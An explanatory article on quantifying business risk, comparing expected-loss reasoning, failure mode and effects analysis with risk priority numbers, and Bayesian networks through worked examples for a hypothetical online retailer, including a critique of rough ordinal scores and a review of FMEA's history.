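# Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Bayesian Networks in Business Risk Assessment, and Where Their Rough Estimates Mislead

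## What does it mean to put a number on a business risk?

Business risk assessment means listing what could go wrong in an organisation, judging how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, and using those judgements to decide where to direct money and attention. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Together, the answers for each event give a scenario, a probability and an amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the full list of these triplets.

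In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team fills in a worksheet with each way a step or part can fail, its causes, its effects and the controls already in place. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. A computer can use the tables to calculate probabilities for any quantity in the diagram, and update them when there is new information about another quantity. *Risk management* (2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques, includes both methods.

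The numbers in a failure mode and effects analysis or a Bayesian network can come from years of incident records or from rough estimates. A rough estimate is a quick figure based on memory and judgement, with no data search and usually no stated range.

### Three risks and their expected losses

A hypothetical online retailer faces three risks. The figures are for the business as it runs today, with its sprinklers, packing checks and other safeguards in place.

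| Risk | How often | Cost each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment outage | 4 times a year | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Warehouse fire | chance of 1 in 200 a year | €6 million | €30,000 |
| Wrong item shipped | 2,000 times a year | €15 | €30,000 |

The last column is the expected loss, which is the yearly frequency or probability of an event multiplied by its cost, or impact. It is a long-run average. Of 200 warehouses like this one, about one burns down in a typical year, and the €6 million loss spread over all 200 comes to €30,000 each. The retailer has only one warehouse, so in any year it loses either €6 million to such a fire or nothing.

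The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which the US government issued for its computer centres, calls the same product annual loss exposure. The Bureau held that estimates within a factor of ten are accurate enough in most cases. It had teams round every cost to a power of ten and every frequency to a step on a similar scale, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. A team could refine a figure later if the choice of a safeguard depended on it.

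With this rounding, the retailer's outage becomes €10,000 once in 100 days, the fire becomes €10 million once in 300 years, and the wrong items become €10 ten times a day. All three come to roughly €30,000 a year. Treating €20,000 as €30,000 does little harm. The more serious problem is that the yearly losses from the fire and the wrong items were already about equal before rounding.

### Equal expected losses, different responses

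Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common phrase "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted a curve showing, for each amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses the expected value as its main definition but also warns that one figure cannot show whether the total comes from many small losses or a few large ones.

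If the packing mistakes happen independently, the yearly count stays within about 90 of 2,000 in nineteen years out of twenty, and the bill stays between roughly €28,700 and €31,300. The finance department can treat it as a running cost. The fire costs nothing in 199 years out of 200 and €6 million in the other. If the retailer has less than that in capital and no insurance, the fire would put it out of business before it could earn the money back.

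Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, worked out how a merchant's wealth should affect his decision to insure. The merchant, in Petersburg, awaits a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli assumed that the value of an extra ruble is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which amounts to valuing wealth by its logarithm. On that rule the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles and go without insurance if it is above. At a premium of 600 rubles, the dividing line rises to 20,478.

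The rule gives clear answers for the retailer too:

- A firm worth €8 million should pay up to about €55,000 a year for full fire cover, nearly twice the expected loss.
- A firm worth €60 million should stop at about €31,600.
- For a firm worth €6 million or less, an uninsured fire takes everything, and the rule favours any premium that leaves the firm something.

The same €8 million firm should pay about three cents above the expected €30,000 to be rid of the year-to-year variation in wrong items.

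A company may not feel the declining value of money as a person does. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, reached a similar result without any assumption about feelings. They argue that an expected value averages over many parallel copies of a business, while a real business lives through one sequence of years in which each loss shrinks the base for later growth. In their example, a shipowner with $100,000 stands to gain $4,000 on a month-long voyage and has a 5% chance of losing a $30,000 ship. Insurance that covers both the ship and the lost profit costs $1,800, which is $100 more than the expected claim, so buying it lowers the owner's expected gain from $2,300 to $2,200 a month. But if the owner reinvests and repeats the voyage on the same proportions, long-run growth is about 2.2% a month with the insurance and 1.9% without. This calculation also uses a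 logarithm, so the two accounts lead to the same decision for different reasons.

Expected loss is still useful under both accounts. Bernoulli noted that the ordinary rule stays approximately right when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth. A chain with 400 such warehouses can budget for two fires a year, much as the retailer budgets for returns. For wrong items, the retailer can compare costs. A scanning system that costs €10,000 a year and halves the mistakes saves €15,000, so it pays for itself. But to protect against a fire, the retailer needs insurance, better sprinklers or stock in a second building, even where these cost more than they save on average.

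### What the firm can count and what it must guess

The retailer can count outages from the payment provider's logs and wrong items from the returns desk's records. Even these figures are imprecise, because some customers keep the wrong item and never complain, and the €5,000 per outage depends on how many shoppers come back later the same day to finish their order. Still, the retailer can check both figures and improve them within a year.

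The warehouse has had no fires in ten years, so its own record is a poor guide to how often to expect one. A ten-year record without a fire would be 95% likely if the true chance were 1 in 200 a year, 82% likely at 1 in 50, and 60% likely at 1 in 20. The record therefore does little to distinguish an expected annual loss of €30,000 from one of €120,000 or €300,000. National fire statistics would help, but somebody still has to judge how similar this warehouse is to the ones in the statistics.

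The international standard separates these two sorts of uncertainty. Variability, as in the throw of dice, remains however much one learns. For example, the retailer may have two outages next year or seven. Lack of knowledge shrinks as data come in, and it accounts for most of the doubt about the fire.

Confusing frequency with probability can also distort a risk estimate. A yearly frequency can be any positive number, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If events occur independently at a steady rate of f per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). For the fire, a frequency of 0.005 gives a probability of 0.00499, which is practically the same. For outages, a frequency of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, and multiplying €5,000 by 0.98 instead of 4 understates the expected yearly loss by about three quarters. According to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, the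 two measures are practically indistinguishable below about 1 in 100.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished the two words differently. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which one can in principle measure, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They defined degrees of belief using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, so that a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. In that sense, "1 in 200" means that the retailer's managers are as confident of a fire next year as they would be of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 200.

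The figure then depends on what the managers know. It would jump if an electrician found scorched wiring, even though the building had not changed. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a man in Los Angeles with a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called reaching in perfectly safe, but people who knew about the snake would not. Kaplan and Garrick also argued that people need probability precisely when they have too little data, so a lack of data is no reason to avoid using it.

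That justifies using a guess but doesn't settle how good the guess is. The National Bureau of Standards suggested bracketing the estimate. In its example, between a hundred and a thousand people know how to divert a payment system's cheques to another address undetected. Fraud must then be much more common than once in thirty years and is probably much rarer than once in ten days, so the team chooses between once in three years and once in a hundred days. The choice depends on how many people know of the weakness and how much dishonesty management tolerates. The Bureau accepted rough figures but warned that nobody can hurry a risk analysis.

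### Conditional probability and independence

People often estimate a probability better in steps. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A) and read "the probability of B given A". The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). TU Delft's flood example multiplies the chance of high water by the chance that the dike breaks given high water, then by the chance of a certain number of deaths given both. The retailer's 1 in 200 could come from the same kind of calculation. If a fire starts in the warehouse in one year out of 20, and the sprinklers fail to contain one fire in ten, the chance of an uncontained fire in a given year is 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200.

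The chain also shows that a risk figure depends heavily on whether it includes existing safeguards. The National Bureau of Standards told teams to leave existing protection out of their estimates and consider it later, when choosing safeguards. If the warehouse had no sprinklers and every fire destroyed it, the retailer's expected loss would be €300,000 a year. Two departments that follow different conventions can report figures for the same building that differ by a factor of ten.

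Swapping the two events in a conditional probability can change its value. Suppose two of the retailer's four yearly outages fall within its ten busiest days. The chance that an outage falls on a busy day is then 1 in 2, while the chance of an outage on a given busy day is about 1 in 5. Someone asked for one of these probabilities can easily give the other by mistake.

Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B) and the probability of both is P(A) × P(B). Outages and busy days are not independent, since half the outages fall on the ten busy days, which make up under 3% of the year. Suppose the retailer signs up a backup payment provider, and each provider is down for one hour in a thousand, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for one hour in a million,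 or about half a minute a year. If both rent space in the same data centre and fail only when it fails, the backup doesn't help, and the retailer still loses nearly nine hours a year.

Expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent. If the individual figures are right, the retailer's three risks have a combined expected loss of €80,000 a year, even if a fire would also cause many wrong shipments. Dependence does change the chance of a very bad year.

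### Scores that give only an order

Euros and yearly frequencies support all this arithmetic because they are measured on ratio scales. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. A nominal scale only names things, as numbers on football shirts name players. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Celsius is one, which is why 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. A ratio scale, such as length, counts or money, has equal steps and a true zero, so only its unit can be changed. If the retailer converts its losses to dollars, every figure changes by the same factor and the fire still costs 1,200 times as much as an outage.

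The 1-to-10 scores in an FMEA are ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The retailer ships a wrong item 400,000 times as often as it expects a fire, yet on a 1-to-10 occurrence scale their scores can differ by at most a factor of ten. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011), a polemical column for quality engineers, takes the strict view that adding such scores is meaningless and multiplying them is worse.

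Statisticians have mostly resisted such strict rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argued that arithmetic Stevens would have forbidden often gives useful results, and that real data do not always fit one of his four types. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal scores is often useful, but added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal.

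## How does a failure mode and effects analysis work?

An FMEA team chooses a process, describes how it runs and asks how each step could fail before it scores any failures. *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses* (Dussault, 1983), a survey for the US Air Force, lists six steps: define the system and what it must do, agree on assumptions, draw a simple model, fill in a worksheet for every probable failure, recommend and evaluate corrections, and report the results. Teams that examine business processes follow much the same order. They usually score each failure as they fill in the worksheet and again after the corrections.

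### Describing the process and listing its failures

Suppose the online retailer wants to examine how it fills an order. Its team first decides where the process starts and stops. If the team leaves out the courier's operations, it writes that down so that nobody assumes the worksheet covers them. The team also agrees on what counts as a failure, for example whether a parcel that arrives a day late is one.

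The team should include people who do the work, such as a picker, a packer, the person who runs the website and whoever looks after the building. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), the Reliability Analysis Center's guide for US defence contractors, allowed a single engineer to do the analysis if they thoroughly understood the system, but few people at a retailer know both the payment software and the warehouse wiring that well.

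The team then draws the steps in order: take payment, store stock, pick, pack, hand over to the courier. For each step, it lists failure modes, the ways the step can fail to do its job. A failure mode is what an observer would see, which may differ from the underlying cause. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example, a crack inside a transistor is the cause and the resulting open circuit is the failure mode.

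People tend to list the failures they remember. To counter this, the US Department of Defense, in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), had contractors check every item against a standard set of conditions: it operates too early, fails to operate when it should, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output partway, or works badly. Applied to the retailer's payment step, the six conditions give:

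- The site charges the card before the customer has confirmed the order.
- The payment page doesn't load.
- Payments go through for some cards and not for others.
- The site charges the card twice.
- The connection drops halfway through a payment.
- The page works but takes a minute to respond.

The retailer's outage figures cover only the second of these. A double charge may lose fewer sales than an outage but cause more complaints, and the retailer had no row for it until somebody went through the list.

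The next step is to list each failure mode's causes, effects and existing controls. The Department of Defense asked for effects at three levels. When a picker takes the wrong item, the local effect is a wrong product in the box, the next effect is a parcel that leaves the building under a correct label, and the end effect is a customer who sends it back. Tracing the effects through these levels shows where a control could interrupt them. Here, the packing table is the last place where the retailer can catch the mistake cheaply.

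The Department also had analysts assume that each failure was the only one in the system, unless operators could not detect it. In that case, analysts had to consider the effects of a second failure. If the retailer's backup payment provider stopped working in March and nobody noticed, an outage at the main provider in June would leave the retailer unable to take payments.

### Scoring the three risks

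The team then needs a scale for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Published scales often rely on words such as "remote" and "frequent", and companies adapt them to their own business. The retailer might use this one:

| Score | Severity: cost each time | Occurrence: how often it happens | Detection: share the controls catch in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under €10 | less than once in 100 years | nearly all |
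| 2 | €10 to €100 | once in 30 to 100 years | about 95% |
| 3 | €100 to €1,000 | once in 10 to 30 years | about 90% |
| 4 | €1,000 to €10,000 | once in 3 to 10 years | about 75% |
| 5 | €10,000 to €50,000 | once in 1 to 3 years | about 50% |
| 6 | €50,000 to €200,000 | 1 to 3 times a year | about 30% |
| 7 | €200,000 to €500,000 | 3 to 12 times a year | about 20% |
| 8 | €500,000 to €1 million | once a month to once a day | about 10% |
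| 9 | €1 million to €5 million | 1 to 30 times a day | about 5% |
| 10 | over €5 million, or a death | more than 30 times a day | none |

A high detection score means that the failure is likely to escape notice, the opposite of what the name suggests. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which lies between 1 and 1,000. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) describes this as the classic version of the method, in which the failures with the highest RPNs get corrective projects first.

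The retailer's worksheet then looks like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Present controls | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take payment | Payment outage | Fault at the provider | Lost orders, €5,000 | Automatic alarm to staff | 4 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| Store stock | Fire destroys the warehouse | Faulty wiring | Loss of €6 million, trading stops | Electrical inspections, sprinklers | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
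| Pick and pack | Wrong item shipped | Similar items on neighbouring shelves | Return and replacement, €15 | Check at the packing table | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |

The risk priority number (RPN) ranks wrong items first and the fire last, although their expected losses are equal. The scores cover the same facts as the euro figures, but multiplying the scores gives a different result, which is one of the RPN's faults.

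The wrong-item row shows why the definitions matter. The returns desk counts 2,000 wrong items a year, but only those that got past the packing check. If the check catches half of all picking mistakes, pickers make 4,000 a year, or about 11 a day. Both figures score 9 here, but they would score differently on a finer scale. The same question came up in the comments on Flaig's article. One reader counted anything that prevents failures under occurrence and anything that stops failures from reaching the customer under detection, while Flaig put both under detection. Teams that follow different rules will score the same warehouse differently.

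Wording matters even more for the fire. The chance of 1 in 200 a year already accounts for the sprinklers. If the team had written "fire starts" as the failure mode, it would have estimated one fire about every 20 years, which gets an occurrence score of 3. With the same severity and detection scores, the RPN would be 150 and the fire would rank first.

Another of Flaig's readers wrote that when a process is new and has no history, teams without experience often give occurrence a high score to be safe. Soon every row looks dangerous, and the ranking no longer helps anyone choose. This is one of the simplest ways a rough estimate can spoil an FMEA.

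### Acting and scoring again

The team names an action, a person and a date for the rows that matter most. Many teams don't rely on the RPN alone. A third reader of Flaig's article gave any safety problem a severity of 10, required action on it whatever the other two scores were, and used the RPN to rank the rest. The Department of Defense had a similar rule. It sorted effects into four categories (catastrophic, critical, marginal and minor) and gave first priority to eliminating failures in the top two. If a contractor could not eliminate one, it had to explain in writing why the design was still acceptable, with the relevant tests, inspections and history.

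Wrong items rank first among the retailer's failures. The scanning system would halve the number of mistakes that reach customers, whether the scanners go to the packing table or to the pickers. At the packing table, they would raise the share of errors caught from half to three quarters, which improves the detection score from 5 to 4 and lowers the RPN from 90 to 72. With the pickers, they would cut mistakes from 4,000 to 2,000 a year, and the packing check would still catch half. But 2,000 mistakes a year still score 9 for occurrence, so the RPN stays at 90. A team that judged the project by its new RPN would approve the first version and might reject the second.

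The worksheet should stay in use after rescoring. Dussault advised teams to update the analysis as the design changes. The retailer would reopen the worksheet when it moves to a new warehouse or changes its payment provider, and check the occurrence scores against a year of returns and outage logs.

### Where the method came from

Many accounts date the method to 1949, when the US military is supposed to have issued a procedure numbered MIL-P-1629. Flaig gives that date, as does *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, from the engineers' association IEEE. A Quality Digest article marked the 75th anniversary in 2024 but noted that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation. The Reliability Analysis Center credited NASA, the US space agency. Dussault placed the standard worksheet formats in the 1950s. *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile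 Applications* (2001), from the engineering society SAE, held that formal methods appeared only in the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry needed them.

The surviving documents support the later dates. The cover of MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's 1980 standard, lists the two documents it replaced, a Navy ship standard from 1974 and a naval aviation standard from 1977, but none from 1949. In *History of FMEA*, on a forum for quality practitioners, Jimmy123 asked who had seen the 1949 procedure. One person confirmed its number but couldn't find the text, and nobody produced a copy.

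An older search gives weak support for the same conclusion. *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Potts, 1977), a thesis by an Air Force captain, drew on more than 700 articles, papers and books and found no military standard that explained how to do the analysis. But the search missed the Navy standard, which was then three years old, so it could have missed other documents too.

The military may well have issued a document in 1949, but that date is unconfirmed. The easily traced documents start in the 1960s: a Westinghouse analysis of a nuclear rocket reactor in 1962, NASA's procedure for the Apollo moon programme in 1966, and SAE's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), for aerospace. The best-supported account is that engineers settled on the worksheet in the 1950s and published general procedures for it in the 1960s.

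Those early analyses dealt with equipment design. According to SAE, Ford's 1988 manual also covered manufacturing and assembly, and it led to a standard for the whole American car industry in 1994. Ford did not invent the method, though some accounts say it did. According to Quality Digest, both Ford and Toyota used it before 1977. Extending the method from parts to processes matters for business use because processes include people, who may pick from the wrong shelf or skip a check.

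Also in 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the US military to rely more on commercial practices, and the Defense Department withdrew its own standard in 1998 without replacing it. By then the method had spread well beyond weapons. In 2002 the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a version for its hospitals. This version scores severity and probability from 1 to 4 and replaces the detection score with a few yes-or-no questions.

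### The criticality number

The 1980 standard contains no RPN and no 1-to-10 scores. It has a different figure, the criticality number, and an FMEA that includes a criticality ranking goes by the longer name of failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, or FMECA. For one failure mode the formula is

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the number of times the part fails per hour, and t is the number of hours it runs. Of those failures, α is the share that take this form, and β is the chance that such a failure leads to the loss in question. The product of all four is the expected number of such losses in time t.

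In the Department's example, a part has a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours, which factors for operating stress, environment and quality raise to 7.2. In a one-hour phase of a mission, two of the part's failure modes, which account for 30% and 20% of its failures, could have critical effects. β is 0.5 for both. The criticality numbers are 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 = 1.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 = 0.72, which add up to 1.80 critical losses per million missions. The other half of the part's failures have only minor effects, and the analyst counts them separately.

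The retailer's fire fits the same formula. Fires start at a rate of 0.05 a year, and one in ten gets past the sprinklers. If faulty wiring causes half of the fires, its criticality number for one year is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0025. The other causes together contribute the same amount, so the total is 0.005, the same 1 in 200 as before. Multiplying that by the cost of such a fire gives the expected loss. An RPN of 50 can't be converted into euros in this way, because none of its three factors is a frequency or an amount of money.

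The criticality number also leaves out severity. The analyst compares failures on a grid with severity along one side and the criticality number along the other, so a frequent nuisance cannot outrank a rare disaster just because its criticality number is higher. The formula has no separate detection score either. Instead, a control that catches failures in time lowers β.

The criticality number is only partly based on measured failure rates, which are the reason engineers often prefer it. In the worked example, the adjustment factors multiply the base rate by 72. The analyst chooses β by judgement, and the Department's guidance allowed anything between 0.10 and 1.00 for a "probable" loss. With β at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the total of 1.80 falls to 0.72, and at 0.9 it rises to 3.24. The analyst may also have to judge the share α when there are no data. The Department warned that criticality numbers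 rest on subjective judgements and should serve only to show relative priorities.

If analysts had no failure rates, the Department let them sort failures into five levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The levels were based on each failure mode's share of the item's overall probability of failure, with anything above 20% counted as frequent. The Reliability Analysis Center called this definition incorrect because the overall probability is unknown when there are no data. The levels can also mislead when the overall probability is known, since a machine that breaks down once in a thousand years, always in the same way, would have a "frequent" failure mode. The Center advised analysts to use the levels as a reference and adapt them to each case.

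### What the method offers apart from the numbers

Much of an FMEA's value comes from filling in the worksheet, before anyone multiplies the scores. To complete the column for present controls, the retailer's team has to find out who gets the payment alarm at night and when an electrician last checked the wiring. If the answer is "nobody" or "never", the team has found something to fix without needing a score. The worksheet also shows single points of failure, where one fault stops the whole process and no backup exists, and it leaves a record that a new warehouse manager can read.

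The Air Force required an FMEA for every major purchase, but each contractor followed its own interpretation, and the managers who received the results had little training in reading them. After about 18 months of reading and interviews, Potts concluded that most of these analyses repeated the reliability engineers' figures. Writing for managers, Potts wanted to separate the method from those figures and thought its real potential lay in informing qualitative decisions.

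The thesis proposed replacing exact failure probabilities with a set of ranges, starting the analysis while a project was still a concept, and keeping a running summary of how the FMEA changed between reviews. A manager could then see how a design change affected the risks and the budget. Potts built a model analysis of a hypothetical system to show how this would work. The thesis is good evidence of how the Air Force used FMEA in managing projects, but it didn't measure whether projects went better with the changes.

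The Department of Defense acknowledged a similar weakness. It said the most common criticism of these analyses was that they did little to improve designs, mainly because they came too late or because the analysts worked apart from the designers. It told contractors that a less detailed analysis in time for a decision was more useful than a detailed one after it. This is probably the best argument for using rough figures in an FMEA, and it applies as much to a retailer about to sign a warehouse lease as to an aircraft maker.

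Dussault found that FMEAs took a great deal of time and produced large amounts of paper, and that many engineers saw failure analysis as a necessary evil. According to TWI, in *What is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)?*, car and aerospace manufacturers and their suppliers often need an FMEA before they can do business. A supplier can meet this demand by copying last year's worksheet and changing the date, without looking for any failures.

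The International Electrotechnical Commission's current standard for the method, IEC 60812 (2018), describes the method's purpose as finding out how an item or process might fail to do its job, so that people can decide what to do about it. The standard covers hardware, software and processes that involve human action, and it makes ranking the failures optional. The Commission's general standard on risk assessment techniques also treats ranking by criticality as a possible second stage, and warns that the method finds single failures but not combinations of them.

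## How does a Bayesian network work, and what does it add?

An FMEA worksheet gives each failure its own row, so it can't show that one event would cause several failures at once. A Bayesian network shows this with arrows from a shared cause to each of the failures.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain quantity as a node with a list of possible states. A port might be open or closed, and a supplier's quality might range from very low to very high. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. The arrows can't form a loop, so no node can influence itself, even indirectly.

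Every node has a probability table, with a row for each combination of states of its direct causes. A node without causes has a single row.

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim about the business. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) explains that analysts often build the diagram from experts' statements that one thing is irrelevant to another. Analysts usually point the arrows from cause to effect, especially when they want to predict what an intervention would do.

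Together, the tables give the probability of every combination of states. To find one, multiply a single number from each table:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × P(X₂ | direct causes of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

Mathematicians call this a factorisation of the joint probability, and it has one factor for each node.

### Two suppliers and one port

Suppose two of the retailer's suppliers, A and B, each send one shipment a month through the same port. The port closes in any given month with probability 0.05. If it closes, each supplier is late with probability 0.9. If it stays open, the probability is 0.1, because factories and lorries cause delays too.

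The network has three nodes, with an arrow from the port to each supplier. There is no arrow between the suppliers, which assumes that a retailer who already knows whether the port is open learns nothing about B from a delay at A. The tables give eight combinations:

| Port | Supplier A | Supplier B | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | late | late | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.0405 |
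| closed | late | on time | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| closed | on time | late | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| closed | on time | on time | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| open | late | late | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0095 |
| open | late | on time | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0855 |
| open | on time | late | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0855 |
| open | on time | on time | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.7695 |

Every other answer comes from adding up rows. For example, the four rows in which A is late add up to 0.14, which is the forecast probability of that delay. B has the same probability of being late.

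Both suppliers are late in two of the rows, so the probability of a double delay is 0.0405 + 0.0095 = 0.05. Each supplier is late 14% of the time, so treating the delays as independent would give 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. A double delay is about two and a half times as likely as that because the suppliers share a port.

The retailer can also reason backwards, from a delay to its cause. It keeps only the rows that match what has happened, then divides the total probability of those with the port closed by the total for all of them. This is Bayes' theorem, which gives the method its name. If the retailer knows only that A is late, the probability that the port is closed rises from 0.05 to 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32. If both are late, it is 0.0405 / 0.05 = 0.81. If A is late and B is on time, it is 0.0045 / 0.09 = 0.05, its original value, because with these figures B's punctual arrival exactly cancels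 the evidence of A's delay.

Learning that A is late also raises the probability that B will be late, from 0.14 to 0.05 / 0.14 = 0.36. The retailer could then start looking for replacement stock before B's shipment is due.

An FMEA would give "supplier A late" and "supplier B late" the same occurrence scores whether or not the two suppliers used the same port, but sharing a port can increase the expected loss. Suppose the retailer keeps enough spare stock to cover one late supplier, but loses €40,000 in sales if both are late. With the shared port, its expected loss is €2,000 a month. If B moved to an equally reliable port that closed independently of the first, the expected loss would fall to €784, so the move would be worth up to about €1,200 a month to the retailer.

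The network needs five probabilities: one for the port and two for each supplier. Listing the probabilities of all eight combinations directly would take seven, since the eight must sum to one. With ten suppliers using the port, the network needs 21 probabilities and the direct list needs 2,047.

Adding up rows soon becomes impractical even for a computer, because thirty yes/no nodes have more than a billion combinations. According to *Managing Risk in the Modern World* (Fenton and Neil, 2007), this kept networks out of practical use until the late 1980s, when researchers found algorithms that split the diagram into small clusters of nodes and pass results between them. No known algorithm is fast for every network, but these algorithms handle many real ones with hundreds of nodes. In 1992, the Danish company Hugin sold the first commercial program to use such an algorithm.

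### When an effect has two possible causes

Fenton and Neil use the example of two colleagues, Martin and Norman, to show that a network can also reason from an effect to its cause, and from that cause to another effect. A train strike, which has a probability of 0.1, can make both men late for work. Martin can also be late because he oversleeps, which has a probability of 0.4. Learning that Norman is late raises the probability of a strike from 0.1 to 0.47, and the probability that Martin is late from 0.45 to 0.54.

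Suppose that Martin is late and nobody has heard from Norman. The network's tables then give a probability of 0.56 that Martin overslept and 0.15 that there is a strike. If Norman turns out to be late too, the probability of a strike rises to 0.59 and the probability that Martin overslept falls to 0.51. It falls, even without new direct evidence about Martin's sleep, because a strike is now a more likely explanation for his lateness. Statisticians call this explaining away.

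The retailer would see the same pattern if supplier A's delays could come from either the port or a faulty machine in A's factory. A delay at B would make the port a more likely cause and the machine a less likely one. Someone reading two rows of a worksheet might well blame the machine, because it has caused A trouble before.

### Why the tables grow

The probabilities in the port example are easy to fill in because each supplier has one cause in the diagram. A yes/no node with n yes/no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Three causes need 8, five need 32 and ten need 1,024.

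More detailed scales make the problem worse. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, count 81 entries for a node with three possible states and three causes that also have three states each. Adding a fourth such cause raises the count to 243. The last entry in each row follows from the others, so experts have somewhat fewer judgements to make, but few will have the patience to complete either table. Fenton and Neil found that experts who filled in a table of 125 entries contradicted themselves in many ways.

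Even a small probability table can be hard to fill in. Coelho, in *Product Development Risk*, interviewed four employees of the Lisbon translation company Unbabel and asked each for the probabilities in one network. Although every node had only two states, the interviewees struggled when a node had four causes, which meant picturing 16 scenarios.

Records often can't fill the gap. Ten years of monthly deliveries give the retailer 120 observations, about six of them from months when the port was closed. If a customs strike also happened in 5% of months, independently of port closures, the retailer would expect both in 0.3 of the 120 months, so it would probably have no data for that row.

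Many published networks therefore depend on expert judgement. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models. Of the 69 models that gave their sources, 18 relied on experts alone and another 41 combined experts with data.

### Noisy-OR and ranked nodes

The noisy-OR rule fills in a whole table from one number per cause. That number, q, is the probability that the cause would produce the effect if it acted alone. The effect fails to appear only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Most versions add a "leak", which is the probability that the effect appears when none of the listed causes is present. For the causes that are present,

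P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

In the port example, the leak is 0.1, and a q of 0.889 for the port gives the 0.9 already in the table. If a customs strike has a q of 0.5, a supplier is late with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when only the strike occurs. If the port is also closed, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.5 = 0.95. With ten causes, the retailer would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

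The rule assumes that the presence of one cause doesn't change the chance that another has its effect. The retailer's backup payment provider breaks this assumption. A failure at either provider alone doesn't stop sales, so both have a q of 0. The rule then puts the probability of an outage with both down at no more than the leak, when an outage is certain. The analyst needs an AND rule or the full table for such cases.

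Käki, Salo and Talluri (2013) chose noisy-OR in *Disruptions in supply networks* because a company may have dozens of suppliers. They accept that the rule can misjudge what happens when several suppliers fail together, but argue that the error is small because this rarely happens. That argument is reasonable for unrelated suppliers but weaker for suppliers that share a port, which are late together much more often than their separate records suggest.

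In practice, noisy-OR also suits only some probability tables. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three existing networks. In two of them, noisy-MAX, the version for nodes with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables well.

Ranked nodes suit quantities that people rate on an ordered scale. Suppose packing accuracy at the retailer depends on staff training and shelf layout, and each of the three is rated on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The full table has 125 entries. With ranked nodes, an expert gives a weight for each cause and a figure for how much the result varies, and a formula calculates the entries.

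A simplified version places the five steps at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If training is high (0.7), layout is low (0.3) and training counts three times as much as layout, the weighted average is 0.6. The formula puts a bell curve around 0.6 and cuts it off at the ends of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.1, packing accuracy has a 0.48 probability of being medium, 0.48 of being high, and about 0.02 each of being low or very high.

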